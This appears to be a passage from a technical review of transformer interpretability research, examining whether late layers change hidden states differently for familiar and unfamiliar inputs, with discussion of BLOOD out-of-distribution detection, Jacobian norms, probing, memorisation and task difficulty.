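A late layer could process familiar and unfamiliar texts differently even if it changed their hidden states by the same amount. For example, it could be more sensitive around unfamiliar texts, so that a slight change in the incoming state would alter its output more. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) tested this in models fine-tuned to classify texts, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*. In all their main tests, the last layer tended to be more sensitive around unfamiliar texts. They called their method for using this sensitivity to detect unfamiliar texts BLOOD ("between-layer out-of-distribution").

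They had expected this because they thought training teaches a network to move smoothly from simple features to abstract ones, but only for the kind of text it trains on. They also expected the gap to be largest in the upper layers, where features are more specific to the task.

### The Jacobian of a layer

If a layer turns the state h into h′, its Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives

J_ij = ∂h′_i / ∂h_j

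Each entry is the rate at which one coordinate of the output changes as one coordinate of the input changes. BLOOD reduces the matrix to its squared Frobenius norm, the sum of all its squared entries:

‖J‖² = Σ J_ij²

The squared Frobenius norm of a layer's Jacobian, divided by the number of coordinates, is the average squared factor by which the layer stretches a very small change to its input in a random direction. If a layer leaves its input unchanged, its Jacobian is the identity matrix, whose squared norm equals the number of coordinates, so the average is 1.

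This is very different from the size of the change between layers. The following layers act on states with two coordinates, x and y:

| What the layer does | Distance it moves (0, 4) | ‖J‖² at (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 2 |
| adds (100, 0) | 100 | 2 |
| rotates by 90° | 5.7 | 2 |
| adds 0.01 · sin(1000x) to y | 0 | 102 |

Adding (100, 0) moves every state by 100, but the Jacobian is still the identity. The sine layer never moves a state by more than 0.01, but near (0, 4) a tiny change in x produces a change in y ten times as large.

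### Estimating the norm with random vectors

The models in the experiment have states with 768 coordinates, so the Jacobian of one layer has almost 590,000 entries. Computing them all would take 768 passes through the layer, so Jelenić and colleagues estimate the Jacobian's squared norm instead.

They first draw a random vector v whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Standard software can compute Jv, the rate at which the output changes as the input moves along v, in a single pass without working out J. They then draw a second random vector w in the same way, take its dot product with Jv and square the result. They repeat this with 50 pairs of vectors and average the squares:

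estimate = average of (wᵀJv)²

This works because wᵀJv is the sum of all the terms w_i J_ij v_j. Squaring the sum gives the square of each term plus products of different terms. The random signs make those products average to zero, which leaves the sum of the J_ij².

For the sine layer at (0, 4), J has rows (1, 0) and (10, 1). If every entry of v and w is 1 or −1 with equal probability, wᵀJv has size 12 a quarter of the time, 10 half the time and 8 a quarter of the time. The average square is (144 + 100 + 100 + 64)/4 = 102, the value in the table.

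Jelenić and colleagues draw the entries from a normal distribution, which gives the same average. With 50 pairs, the typical error is about 20% if the layer is sensitive in many directions and up to 40% if it is sensitive in only one. This noise makes the ranking of texts less reliable and pushes AUROC towards 0.5. They note in an appendix that using the squared length of Jv directly would be less noisy.

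### Last-layer and all-layer scores

The experiment used RoBERTa and ELECTRA, two 12-layer models from 2019 and 2020 with 125 and 110 million parameters. Both are encoders, which read a whole text at once and do not generate a continuation. Jelenić and colleagues fine-tuned each model on eight classification tasks, with five runs per task. Held-out texts from the same task were ID, and an equal number of sentences from the One Billion Word Benchmark, a collection of news text, were OOD. They calculated the Jacobian score at a special marker at the start of each text. These are the average AUROC values for the last layer alone and for an average over all layers:

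| Fine-tuning task | RoBERTa, all | RoBERTa, last | ELECTRA, all | ELECTRA, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment of film reviews | 0.506 | 0.728 | 0.744 | 0.781 |
| Subjectivity of film texts | 0.520 | 0.747 | 0.741 | 0.774 |
| AG News, news topics | 0.775 | 0.620 | 0.657 | 0.803 |
| TREC, types of question | 0.696 | 0.953 | 0.975 | 0.989 |
| BigPatent, types of patent | 0.872 | 0.895 | 0.861 | 0.967 |
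| Amazon reviews, types of product | 0.914 | 0.932 | 0.846 | 0.917 |
| Film descriptions, genres | 0.882 | 0.852 | 0.805 | 0.906 |
| 20 Newsgroups, discussion topics | 0.835 | 0.720 | 0.776 | 0.825 |

The last layer did better than the all-layer average on all eight tasks for ELECTRA and on five for RoBERTa. On SST-2, RoBERTa's all-layer average was no better than chance, while its last layer scored 0.728. But on AG News and 20 Newsgroups, RoBERTa's last layer did clearly worse than the all-layer average.

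The all-layer score can be low even when the earlier layers contain useful information, because the average gives every layer's raw score the same weight and the layers with the largest Jacobians therefore dominate it. When Jelenić and colleagues learned a weight for each layer from a small labelled sample, detection usually improved on both scores.

The paper is also slightly unclear about where the last layer ends. In its formulas, the last layer outputs the class scores, but the discussion is about changes between hidden states. If the formulas are right, part of the effect comes from the classifier added for fine-tuning, which a generative model does not have.

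BLOOD has the practical advantage of needing only the model and no examples of ID text. Its last-layer score beat all six other methods with this advantage on seven tasks in ELECTRA and three in RoBERTa. However, Mahalanobis distance from the fine-tuning data did better than BLOOD in 15 of the 16 comparisons. When ID examples are available, a state's position is therefore usually more informative than the layer's sensitivity around it.

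Jelenić and colleagues did not match the groups by length, although a news sentence is usually much shorter than a patent summary. BLOOD does not average over tokens, which avoids one way that length can distort a score. But attention at the marker still draws on more tokens in a longer text, so length could explain part of the gap.

### New topics and new sources

BLOOD was much weaker when the unfamiliar texts differed only in topic. Jelenić and colleagues fine-tuned the models on half of the 20 Newsgroups topics and treated the other half as OOD. BLOOD's last-layer AUROC was 0.616 for RoBERTa and 0.625 for ELECTRA. The model's highest class probability, a much simpler score, had AUROCs of 0.695 and 0.632.

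Gulati, Dong and colleagues (2024) independently found the same weakness in *Out-of-Distribution Detection through Soft Clustering with Non-Negative Kernel Regression*. They used Sentence-BERT, a small encoder for comparing texts, and treated classes missing from the fine-tuning data as OOD. In all seven tests, BLOOD had the lowest AUROC of the methods compared. Its AUROC was 0.66–0.72 on 20 Newsgroups, 0.70–0.74 on questions from bank customers and 0.87 on requests to a digital assistant.

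BLOOD compared better with the other methods when the task stayed the same but the source of the texts changed. With film reviews as ID and Yelp reviews as OOD, it reached 0.627 in RoBERTa and 0.594 in ELECTRA. These scores are modest, but no other method did better, and in ELECTRA every other method ranked the groups backwards.

The models classified the Yelp reviews more accurately than the film reviews they had trained on. RoBERTa's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 94% on Yelp and 88% on the film reviews. High sensitivity therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model is failing on an input.

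### What fine-tuning does to the upper layers

To find out where the difference came from, Jelenić and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved each text's hidden state at each layer. They found much larger movements in the upper layers. This measure compares the same layer before and after fine-tuning, so it differs from adjacent-layer change, which compares consecutive layers of one model.

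Fine-tuning can move a layer's state a long way while shrinking the change that layer makes. Suppose a text's states at the last two layers are (1, 0) and (1, 1) before fine-tuning, and (5, 0) and (5, 0.1) afterwards. The last state has moved 4.1 units, but the change made by the last layer has shrunk from 1 to 0.1.

The residual stream carries a difference that arises in an early layer into the later states, where further differences can add to it. Larger movement in the upper layers therefore does not prove that fine-tuning changed those layers' parameters most.

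Jelenić and colleagues propose that fine-tuning mainly changes the region of hidden states that in-distribution (ID) texts occupy, making the layers smoother there while they keep their original sharpness elsewhere. To test this, they estimated how often fine-tuning moved the hidden state of a random ID text further than that of a random out-of-distribution (OOD) text. In ELECTRA's last layer, the ID text's state moved further in 76–99% of pairs, depending on the task, which fits the proposal well.

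In RoBERTa, the figure was 60–74% on the four tasks with the fewest classes but only 34–50% on the other four. On Amazon reviews, fine-tuning therefore usually moved the unfamiliar texts further. Jelenić and colleagues suggest that complex tasks require larger adjustments, which also make the layers sharper outside the in-distribution region.

With this addition, the explanation fits either result, so direct measurements of the Jacobian are more informative. Jelenić and colleagues plotted the scores before and after fine-tuning on Amazon reviews, and RoBERTa did become sharper around the OOD texts. It is less clear that complexity was the reason, because by the paper's own measure the Amazon task is simpler than SST-2, despite having 12 classes instead of 2.

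They also reduced three of the tasks to two classes each. In RoBERTa, ID states then moved further than OOD states in 70–84% of pairs, and the last-layer AUROC fell on all three tasks, though only slightly for film descriptions. In ELECTRA, the AUROC fell from 0.967 to 0.717 on patents but changed by only about 0.01 on the other two tasks. The two-class versions also had fewer training texts and used the same number of epochs, so the models trained for fewer steps (about a third as many for patents). Either the simpler task or the shorter training could explain the weaker sharpening.

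Results from image classifiers suggest that the importance of the last layer depends on how a model was trained. Jelenić and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer, and its last-layer score beat the average in three of four tests. They also trained ResNets, which are convolutional networks, from scratch. There the average worked well, at 0.78–0.87, while the last-layer score was at chance or ranked the groups backwards. This is consistent with the idea that starting from a pretrained model concentrates the ID–OOD difference in the late layers, but the networks also differ in architecture, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

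### Smooth layers can still make large changes

Early stabilisation predicts small late updates for familiar inputs, but a layer with low sensitivity can still make a large update. RoBERTa and ELECTRA normalise after adding each update, as the original transformer did. This divides the sum by its standard deviation, and the Jacobian shrinks by the same factor. If a layer adds a constant update large enough to double that standard deviation, ‖J‖² falls to a quarter. In these models, a larger update can therefore lead to a lower BLOOD score.

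A layer can also be smooth because it maps many states close together. If it maps every state in a region to the same point, its Jacobian is zero inside that region, but a state five units from that point still moves five units. Fine-tuning a classifier could plausibly have this effect, since texts of the same class should get the same label. The late layers might then move familiar texts a long way while responding very little to small differences between them.

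### The tunnel effect

Work on image classifiers has found late layers that compress familiar classes. *The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2023) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the hidden states at each layer of a fixed network. A probe's accuracy shows how easily the classes can be separated at that depth.

The networks separated the classes well before the final layer. In a 19-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, probes reached 95% of the final accuracy by layer 7. Masarczyk and colleagues call the layers up to that point the extractor and the rest the tunnel. In the tunnel, the states of each class drew closer together and the centres of the classes moved apart. The number of directions in which the states varied fell to about the number of classes.

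This compression discards information about other kinds of image. When probes were trained to recognise ten classes from another dataset, CIFAR-100, their accuracy fell inside the tunnel. Yet in one of the networks, CKA between the tunnel's layers remained high, so the arrangement of the states seemed to change little. Layers can therefore lose information that matters for unfamiliar inputs while remaining highly similar to one another.

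The parameters of tunnel layers changed little during training, but resetting them to their initial values made the network much less accurate.

The effect is far from universal. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained 8,604 probes on 64 image networks and found strong tunnels in 39 and negligible ones in 4. More classes, higher image resolution and random variations of the training images all weakened the effect. Among widely used networks pretrained on the thousand classes of ImageNet, only ResNet-50 had a tunnel. This compression therefore seems most likely after training on a narrow dataset. The arithmetic experiments also used narrow training data, but with a language model instead of an image network.

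### Which layer works best as data change

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, extended this kind of probing to large pretrained transformers, including 15 vision models and nine language models. In the vision models, they trained probes on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and tested them on versions with increasing blur, noise, snow or loss of contrast. As the corruption became more severe, the best accuracy came from earlier layers.

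This could mean that late layers lose useful information as images depart from the pretraining data. But the corrupted images also differed from those used to train the probes. The early layers may contain features that survive blur and noise better, in which case the shift would be weaker evidence about pretraining.

Probing a vision transformer before and after fine-tuning gives clearer evidence about the late layers. After pretraining alone, probes on the middle layers were the most accurate on images unlike the pretraining data. After fine-tuning on those images, probe accuracy rose steadily with depth up to the last layers. Fine-tuning had made the late layers useful for the new data, and BLOOD's results suggest that it similarly reworks the upper layers of text encoders.

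The nine language models came from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and had 1 to 12 billion parameters. On 24 text-classification tasks, probes usually worked best 50–70% of the way through the network. Odonnat and colleagues did not vary how far the texts departed from a reference, so the finding that the best layer moves earlier applies only to the vision models. A middle-layer peak also does not show where the hidden states stop changing. Late layers may turn general information about a text into a prediction of its next token, which would make even familiar text harder to classify.

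### Sensitivity in generative models

*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) calculated Jacobians for the separate parts of a language model. Attention and the feed-forward sublayer amplified small disturbances, while normalisation and the residual connection counteracted the amplification. A large Jacobian in one sublayer therefore does not necessarily make the whole layer highly sensitive.

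The identity part of the Jacobian comes from carrying the old state forward. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) reports that removing this part left 96% of the Jacobian's norm in early layers and 52% in late ones. The identity part is the same for every text, so it could hide a late-layer difference between familiar and unfamiliar texts. A comparison of the two in such models should therefore subtract it first.

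The BLOOD results make it more plausible that fine-tuning Llama 2 on MultiArith changed how its late layers respond to those problems. They do not show that the late updates became smaller, because BLOOD studied encoders that output class labels, and measured sensitivity rather than update size. To connect the two findings, someone would need to measure the length and Jacobian of each layer's update in Llama 2, on the same arithmetic problems, before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning reduced sensitivity on MultiArith but left the updates as long as before, BLOOD's explanation could be right for Llama 2 even though the early-stabilisation explanation was wrong.

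## Rare words, memorised passages and scrambled text

In the experiments on arithmetic problems and text classifiers, familiar inputs were those that resembled a fine-tuning set. But a word or passage can also be familiar because it appeared many times in the pretraining data or a few lines earlier in the same prompt. If familiarity of any kind makes hidden states stabilise early, late layers should change them less for common words, memorised passages and repeated phrases than for rare words, new passages and scrambled text.

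### Rare and frequent words

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained six-layer transformers on the same data with three objectives. One model learned to predict the next word, one to translate, and one to recover hidden or replaced words (a masked language model). They grouped tokens by frequency and measured the PWCCA distance between each group's states at neighbouring layers. This distance is near zero when a linear map can predict one layer's states from the previous layer's.

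In the next-word model, frequent tokens changed more than rare ones at every layer, but the gap narrowed towards the top. Frequent tokens also changed more in the translation model, where the gap did not narrow. In the masked model, rare tokens changed more than frequent ones in the top layers.

Voita and colleagues attribute the masked model's behaviour to two stages of processing. Its states first lose some information about the word at their own position while they gather context. The top two layers then recover that word's identity, which apparently takes more change if the word is rare. The next-word model doesn't need to rebuild the current word, because its top layers predict the next one, and it shows no extra late change for rare words. This second result is more relevant here, because the current language models discussed so far mostly predict the next token.

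PWCCA distance does not measure how far a token's state moves, however. It measures how much a layer rearranges the differences *within* a group. Suppose each state is a single number, in which case PWCCA is just the size of the correlation between the old and new values:

| Group | States before | Update | States after | Distance each token moves | PWCCA distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, −0.3, 0.3, −0.3 | 0.2, −0.4, 0.4, −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.68 |
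| B | −3, −3, 3, 3 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | −2, −4, 4, 2 | 1 | 0.05 |

The tokens in group B move more than three times as far, but their PWCCA distance is much smaller because they were already so different from one another.

Real groups of frequent and rare tokens may differ in the same way. A frequent group contains many occurrences of a few words such as "the". Occurrences of the same word start with nearly the same vector, so most of their later differences come from context. A rare group contains many different words, whose vectors differ from the start. Frequent tokens could therefore have a higher PWCCA distance than rare ones even if every token moved equally far.

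Voita and colleagues also found that rare tokens usually influenced the other tokens in a sentence more than common ones did. They measured this influence by stopping the other tokens from attending to one token at a given layer and recording how much the other tokens' states changed. In the next-word model, the rarest tokens had an extreme influence at every layer. This effect disappeared when the researchers replaced 10% of the input words at random during training, which suggests that it came from overfitting. A text with many rare words could still show unusual change at the common words around them, which measuring only the rare words would miss.

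### Memorised passages

Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, studied 20 open models whose training data is public. (This is a different Chen from the one who measured the share of late-settling tokens in written solutions.) They gave each model 32 tokens from its own training data and had it generate the next 32. They counted a passage as memorised if all 32 generated tokens matched the original, and as unmemorised if none did. The unmemorised passages were therefore also in the training data.

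The researchers applied the logit lens at every layer. For both memorised and non-memorised tokens, the decoded probability rose slowly in the early layers and sharply in the later ones. In the later layers it was higher for memorised tokens, often by more than 0.5. The sharp late rise is therefore probably a general part of producing an output, and a model's prediction can still change a great deal in the late layers even on text it has memorised.

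Memorised predictions could have the lead without settling earlier. Suppose one token's probability is 0.60 at some layer and 0.90 at the final layer, while another's is 0.20 and 0.30 at the same layers. The first token has a large lead, but both have reached two thirds of their final probability. Comparing the layers at which each group reaches a fixed share of its final probability would show whether memorised predictions settle earlier.

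The memorised and unmemorised passages also differ in content. In the largest Pythia model, 74% of the memorised passages were code or other strictly structured text, and only 9% were ordinary prose. Unmemorised passages tended to contain rarer tokens.

In another test, Chen and colleagues added random noise to the hidden states at the first layer, with a standard deviation of 10–50% of the states' typical size, and compared the noisy and clean runs layer by layer. Similarity was low in the early layers and recovered later, but it recovered less for memorised passages. BLOOD found the opposite in fine-tuned classifiers, where the last layer was less sensitive around familiar text. The two results can both be true, because BLOOD measures one layer's response to a tiny disturbance, whereas this experiment follows a large one through the whole network. Together, though, they make it hard to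 argue that familiar text is more stable in general.

Which layers are responsible for memorisation is also unclear. Chen and colleagues disabled individual attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention sublayer) and found that those that mattered for memorised text across many domains were mostly in the early-to-middle layers. They suggest that early layers retrieve the passage and late layers turn it into output. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) distinguishes memorised passages that a model can guess from those it must recall. Attention contributed most at layer 6 for guessed passages and at the last layer, layer 36, for recalled ones. The middle layers mattered most for passages the model had not memorised, so in that model the text that depended most on the final layers was memorised text.

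### Stock phrases and facts in GPT-2 XL

An older line of evidence concerns how early a model finds what it needs to complete a phrase. Causal tracing adds noise to one input word, which makes the right completion less likely. It then restores the original hidden state at one position and one layer at a time, to find where this brings the completion back. In GPT-2 XL, restoring the state at the noised word helps in the earlier layers and restoring it at the final token helps in the later ones. The handover between them comes at different depths for different prompts:

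| Prompt | Example | Layers of the handover, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Stock string | ".co.", completed by "uk" | about 7–13 |
| Stock English phrase | "From Wikipedia, the free", completed by "encyclopedia" | about 15–22 |
| Fact | "The capital city of Wales is called", completed by "Cardiff" | about 25–35 |

This order fits the idea that the most familiar sequences need the fewest layers, but it comes from only about 40 prompts, and GPT-2 XL tends to predict stock strings with higher probability than facts. The facts are also familiar from pretraining, so the difference may be between copying a sequence and looking up an association. Restoring the final token's state at layer 15 shows only that this state contains enough information for the remaining layers to produce "uk", and those layers may still change the state a great deal.

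### Random tokens and the spread of states

Scrambled text offers better control, because researchers can start from an ordinary passage and change only one property. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, took Wikipedia passages and replaced a growing share of their tokens with random ones from the vocabulary. They then measured how widely the token states within each passage were spread in Pythia-410M, using a quantity called prompt entropy:

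S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue of ZZᵀ divided by the sum of all its eigenvalues, where the rows of the matrix Z are the states of the passage's tokens. The entropy is log 4, or about 1.39, for four perpendicular states of equal length, and zero for four states that point in the same direction.

Random tokens raised the entropy most in the first few layers and less in deeper ones. If the difference really shrinks with depth, the early layers must process random and ordinary text differently to reduce it. The unusual change would then occur early in the network, which the early-stabilisation claim does not predict.

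A massive activation could also produce this apparent robustness. Suppose a passage has one state of length 1,000 and 99 states of length 10, all at right angles to the long one. The entropy is 0.10 if the 99 states are at right angles to one another and 0.06 if they all point the same way. Both values are close to zero on a scale that runs up to 4.6, so the entropy barely reflects a large difference among 99 of the 100 tokens. Recalculating the entropy without the affected token would show whether the deeper layers of Pythia-410M are robust.

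Skean and colleagues also replaced tokens with others from the same passage, so that words repeated. This sharply lowered the entropy in the middle layers. Both experiments measured how the states were arranged at each layer, but not how far any state moved between layers.

### A peak in dimension that depends on the points

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which a set of points varies locally. For example, a curved line has an intrinsic dimension of 1 even in a space with 4,096 coordinates. Researchers estimate it from the distances between neighbouring points. In d dimensions, the radius of a sphere around a point has to grow by a factor of about 2^(1/d) to include twice as many neighbours. The factor is 2 for a line, 1.41 for a surface and 1.07 in ten dimensions.

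In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) collected the last-token states of thousands of 20-token sequences in five 32-layer models and estimated the dimension of the whole set at each layer. On ordinary text, the dimension peaked between about layers 7 and 20 in four of the models, and somewhat later in OPT. When they shuffled the words of the corpus before cutting it into sequences, the dimension stayed low at every layer. The peak also grew during training, so they attribute it to learned processing of language.

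Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, found the reverse, although all four of their models were among those five. In Llama 3 8B, shuffling 2,244 texts raised the peak in the early-to-middle layers. They estimated the dimension of the 1,024 token states within each text, not of the last-token states across texts, and they attribute the disagreement to this difference. The tokens of a coherent text share a subject, which probably confines their states to fewer directions, and shuffling removes this constraint. Across different texts, the last token of a coherent sequence can reflect what that sequence means, and shuffling leaves much less meaning to reflect.

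Scrambled text can therefore appear either simpler or more complex than ordinary text at the same depth. Viswanathan and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the dimension at every layer, and it separated malicious from harmless prompts with 90–95% accuracy. Like the results for Saghir's features, this shows that labelled groups can be separated, but not that unfamiliar inputs have higher values.

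*Probing Geometry of Next Token Prediction Using Cumulant Expansion* (2025) compares ordinary and shuffled prompts through the tuned lens. It describes the decoded predictions by their cumulants, statistics that include the variance and measures of a distribution's finer shape. On ordinary prompts, the higher cumulants rose through the middle layers, levelled off and fell slightly near the end. On shuffled prompts they stayed near zero throughout, so by this measure the unfamiliar text changed less with depth. This may be partly because a tuned lens can decode unfamiliar text badly.

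### How long an earlier prompt lingers

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) reports that deep layers respond to whether a text is coherent. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, each followed by the same continuation, and measured the difference between the two runs' hidden states. After t tokens of continuation, this difference had shrunk roughly in proportion to t^(−α), so a larger α means that the prompt's effect fades faster.

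Xiang then shuffled the sentences of the continuation, leaving each sentence intact. For prompts that differed by one word, shuffling lowered α from 0.60 to 0.48 in the last layer of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. At these values, the difference would shrink by a factor of about 4 on coherent text, but only about 3 on shuffled text, with each tenfold increase in distance into the text. Shuffling had almost no effect in the first four layers and none at any depth in an untrained Pythia model, so the effect depends on what the deep layers learn in training.

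The effect was weaker in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, where α fell by at most 0.06. On shuffled text, forgetting sped up along the continuation in the smaller Pythia model but slowed down in the larger one. Xiang suggests, but did not test, that coherent text gives the deep layers relevant recent material to attend to instead of the prompt.

This change is measured along the text at a single layer. A deep layer could retain information from the old prompt for longer and still add an update of the usual length.

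### A word that keeps coming back

Repeating a word makes it familiar within the prompt. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, the output of some feed-forward sublayers shrinks when the same sentence about a dog appears twenty times in a row. At the word "dog", the output shrinks by more than 40% at layer 10, less at layer 20, and steeply again at layer 30. It does not shrink at layer 34, and at layer 35, near the end of the model, it grows with each repetition.

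These measurements are more comparable to the 2024 curve than most of the evidence from altered text is, because the feed-forward output is part of the layer's update. However, they cover only five layers and essentially one word, and they leave out attention. Later repetitions also come further into the text, so their position could cause a decline. This is less likely because the decline disappears at layers 10 and 20 when other sentences are placed between the repetitions, and at layer 30 when the sentence is paraphrased. Position alone should have produced a decline in every case.

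If the pattern is general, repeating text within a prompt reduces the feed-forward part of the update in the middle layers and increases it in the last layers. When the model strongly predicts another repetition, the last layers may need a large update to produce that prediction.

### Comparing the directions

These are the results that bear most directly on the late layers:

| Less familiar input | Measure | Late layers, compared with the more familiar input |
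|---|---|---|
| Rare words, next-word model (Voita and colleagues) | PWCCA distance | the gap fades |
| Rare words, masked model (Voita and colleagues) | PWCCA distance | more change |
| Unmemorised passages (Chen and colleagues) | decoded probability | a similar burst, at a lower level |
| Facts instead of stock phrases, GPT-2 XL | effect of restoring a state | the final token gets the information later |
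| Random tokens (Skean and colleagues) | spread of token states | less difference than in early layers |
| Shuffled sentences (Xiang) | trace of an earlier prompt | the trace lasts longer |
| Early uses of a repeated word, Qwen3-4B | size of feed-forward output | smaller output at layer 35 |

Only the results from the masked model and GPT-2 XL clearly point towards early stabilisation. The masked model was trained on a different objective from current chat models, and the tracing in GPT-2 XL measures when information arrives, not how much the state changes afterwards. The result for the repeated word points against early stabilisation in the layer nearest the output.

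The disagreement is not strong evidence against early stabilisation, because almost none of these experiments measured a whole layer's update. A more direct test would take a passage that a model has memorised and shuffle all its words except the last. This would remove the familiar order but keep the final token, its position, the text's length and the frequency of every word. Measuring the length and angle of each layer's update at the final token would then show whether the loss of familiarity makes the late layers change the representation more. Shuffling would also make the next token much harder to predict, so the test would not fully isolate the effect of familiarity.

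## Whether difficulty or error explains late change instead

Unfamiliar inputs are often harder, and models get more of them wrong. If late layers change the hidden state more on hard problems or when the model makes a mistake, unfamiliar inputs will show more late change on average even if familiarity itself has no effect. The 2024 arithmetic study is open to this objection because it classed problems as OOD partly based on whether the base model failed them.

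Separating familiarity from difficulty takes four kinds of problem. For a model fine-tuned on word problems about shopping, they could be:

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Tom buys 3 pens, then 5 more. How many has he bought? | the same kind of story with nine purchases and four refunds |
| Unfamiliar | Which day comes after Tuesday? | What is the period of sin(3x) + cos(5x)? |

Late change should be greater in the bottom row than in the top row if familiarity drives it, and greater in the right-hand column than in the left if difficulty does. Comparing only the pens with the trigonometry cannot separate these two explanations. Any of the four cells can contain both right and wrong answers, because a model can get an easy problem wrong and a hard one right. Researchers cannot decide in advance which answers will be wrong, but they can compare right and wrong answers within one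 cell.

If unfamiliar problems are more often hard, late change can seem strongly related to familiarity even when it depends only on difficulty. Suppose late change is 1 for every easy problem and 2 for every hard one, whether or not the problem is familiar. If 80% of the ID problems are easy and 80% of the OOD problems are hard, late change averages 1.2 for ID and 1.8 for OOD, and it separates the groups with an AUROC of 0.80. Among the easy problems alone, or the hard ones alone, the AUROC is 0.5.

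### Family stories with two to ten steps

Curth and colleagues varied difficulty while keeping the subject and wording nearly the same. Their stories list family relations, and the model has to complete the last sentence. In a two-step story, Michael has a son, the son has a sister called Elizabeth, and the model has to fill in that Elizabeth is Michael's "daughter". Each further step adds a sentence. They generated 100 stories for each length from 2 to 10 steps and allowed only 14 answers, each a single token, so that they could look for the answer at one position. The pretrained models had 120 million to 14 billion parameters and came from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families.

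In every model, the logit lens gave family words a high probability from about two thirds of the way through the network. In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer regardless of story length. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-Reasoning, it began to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. This is some evidence that hard problems take more layers, though it concerns when the right answer first appears rather than when the prediction stops changing.

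In the final layers of almost all the models, the prediction then became less certain, as the probability of family words dipped and the decoded distribution spread out again. On ten-step stories, Phi-4-Reasoning ranked the right answer first in up to 50% of cases at intermediate layers but in only 10% at the end, where its top token was often a row of underscores. Curth and colleagues suspect that this model's later training had prepared it for a different prompt format. If so, the late layers undid correct answers partly because of the format rather than because the reasoning was unfinished.

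To trace when a model uses each relation, the researchers changed one word in a story, such as "brother" to "uncle", and kept cases where this changed the model's answer. They then ran the changed story but put back the original hidden state at one layer and one token. They measured how much of the original answer's lead returned:

recovery = (lead after restoring − lead in changed story) / (lead in original story − lead in changed story)

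The lead is the original answer's score minus the new answer's score. If the lead is 3 in the original story, −2 in the changed story and 1 after restoring, the change lowered it by 5 and restoring raised it by 3, so recovery is 3/5, or 0.6. Negative recovery counts as zero. As in the tracing of GPT-2 XL, restoring the changed word works until its information has moved to other tokens, and restoring the final token works once the information has arrived there.

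In longer stories, information generally left the changed word at earlier layers. When the stories originally mentioned only brothers and sisters, information in the longer ones also tended to reach the final token earlier, but this did not hold for stories with more varied relations. Pretrained models therefore seem to use more layers on longer stories partly by starting earlier, which does not require extra change in the late layers.

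An appendix comes closer to testing whether difficulty alone raises late change, because it measures the updates directly. In pretrained models, relative change was slightly larger for longer stories in some middle-to-late layers, but only when averaged over all the prompt's tokens. It did not increase with story length at the final token, where the model has to give the answer.

The average relative change could rise simply because longer stories have more tokens. The first token often has a massive activation, and its state then hardly changes in the middle layers, which lowers the average less in a longer story. If the first token didn't change at all and every other token changed by the same nonzero relative amount, the average would be about 4% higher for 75 tokens than for 20, roughly the lengths of a ten-step and a two-step story.

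### Fine-tuning on the stories

Curth and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, using either full fine-tuning or low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, while LoRA here trained small additions to the parameters of the attention sublayers. Models trained either way solved new stories of the lengths used in training.

In the fully fine-tuned models, the logit lens showed the right answer at later layers for longer stories, especially in the larger models. In the LoRA models, the answer appeared at about the same depth for every story length. Restoring hidden states revealed an effect of difficulty in both kinds of model. For longer stories, they began combining information earlier and finished later.

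In almost all the fine-tuned models, the cosine between the update and the state was also markedly lower for longer stories. The researchers take this to mean that the layers were adding more new information. For a given magnitude, updates with a lower cosine also turn the state more. Harder inputs may therefore change the state's direction more after fine-tuning on a narrow task, even when they are familiar in kind.

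But the effects were clearest in the fully fine-tuned models, which could do little besides the task they were trained on. Full fine-tuning of GPT-2 Large raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 15.6 to over 1,000, while LoRA left it at 15.7. The fully fine-tuned models also did worse on stories with 11 to 15 steps, which the LoRA models handled. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to use all its layers on the story lengths it was trained on has no spare layers for longer ones.

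This experiment already includes most of the conditions needed for a four-way test. The researchers fine-tuned one set of models on stories with 2–5 steps and another on stories with 2–10 steps. An eight-step story requires the same reasoning from both sets, but only the second was trained on stories that long. Comparing their late updates on the same eight-step stories would show the effect of familiarity with difficulty held constant. The published plots mainly show the models trained on 2–10 steps.

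### Averaging over a written answer

Hu and colleagues concluded that models do not use more of their depth on harder tasks. They compared results on HellaSwag and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (grade school) and AIME24 (high-school competition). On average across their results for twelve models, updates switch from cancelling to reinforcing 62% of the way through the network on HellaSwag and 66% on both mathematics sets.

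The difference is small but consistent in direction. The transition came later on AIME24 than on HellaSwag in seven of the twelve models and at the same layer in the other five, though the models are not independent, because they are three versions of each of four sizes. Difficulty is still a doubtful explanation, because AIME24 is far harder than GSM8K and the transition came at almost the same point on average for both. It may instead depend on whether the text is mathematical.

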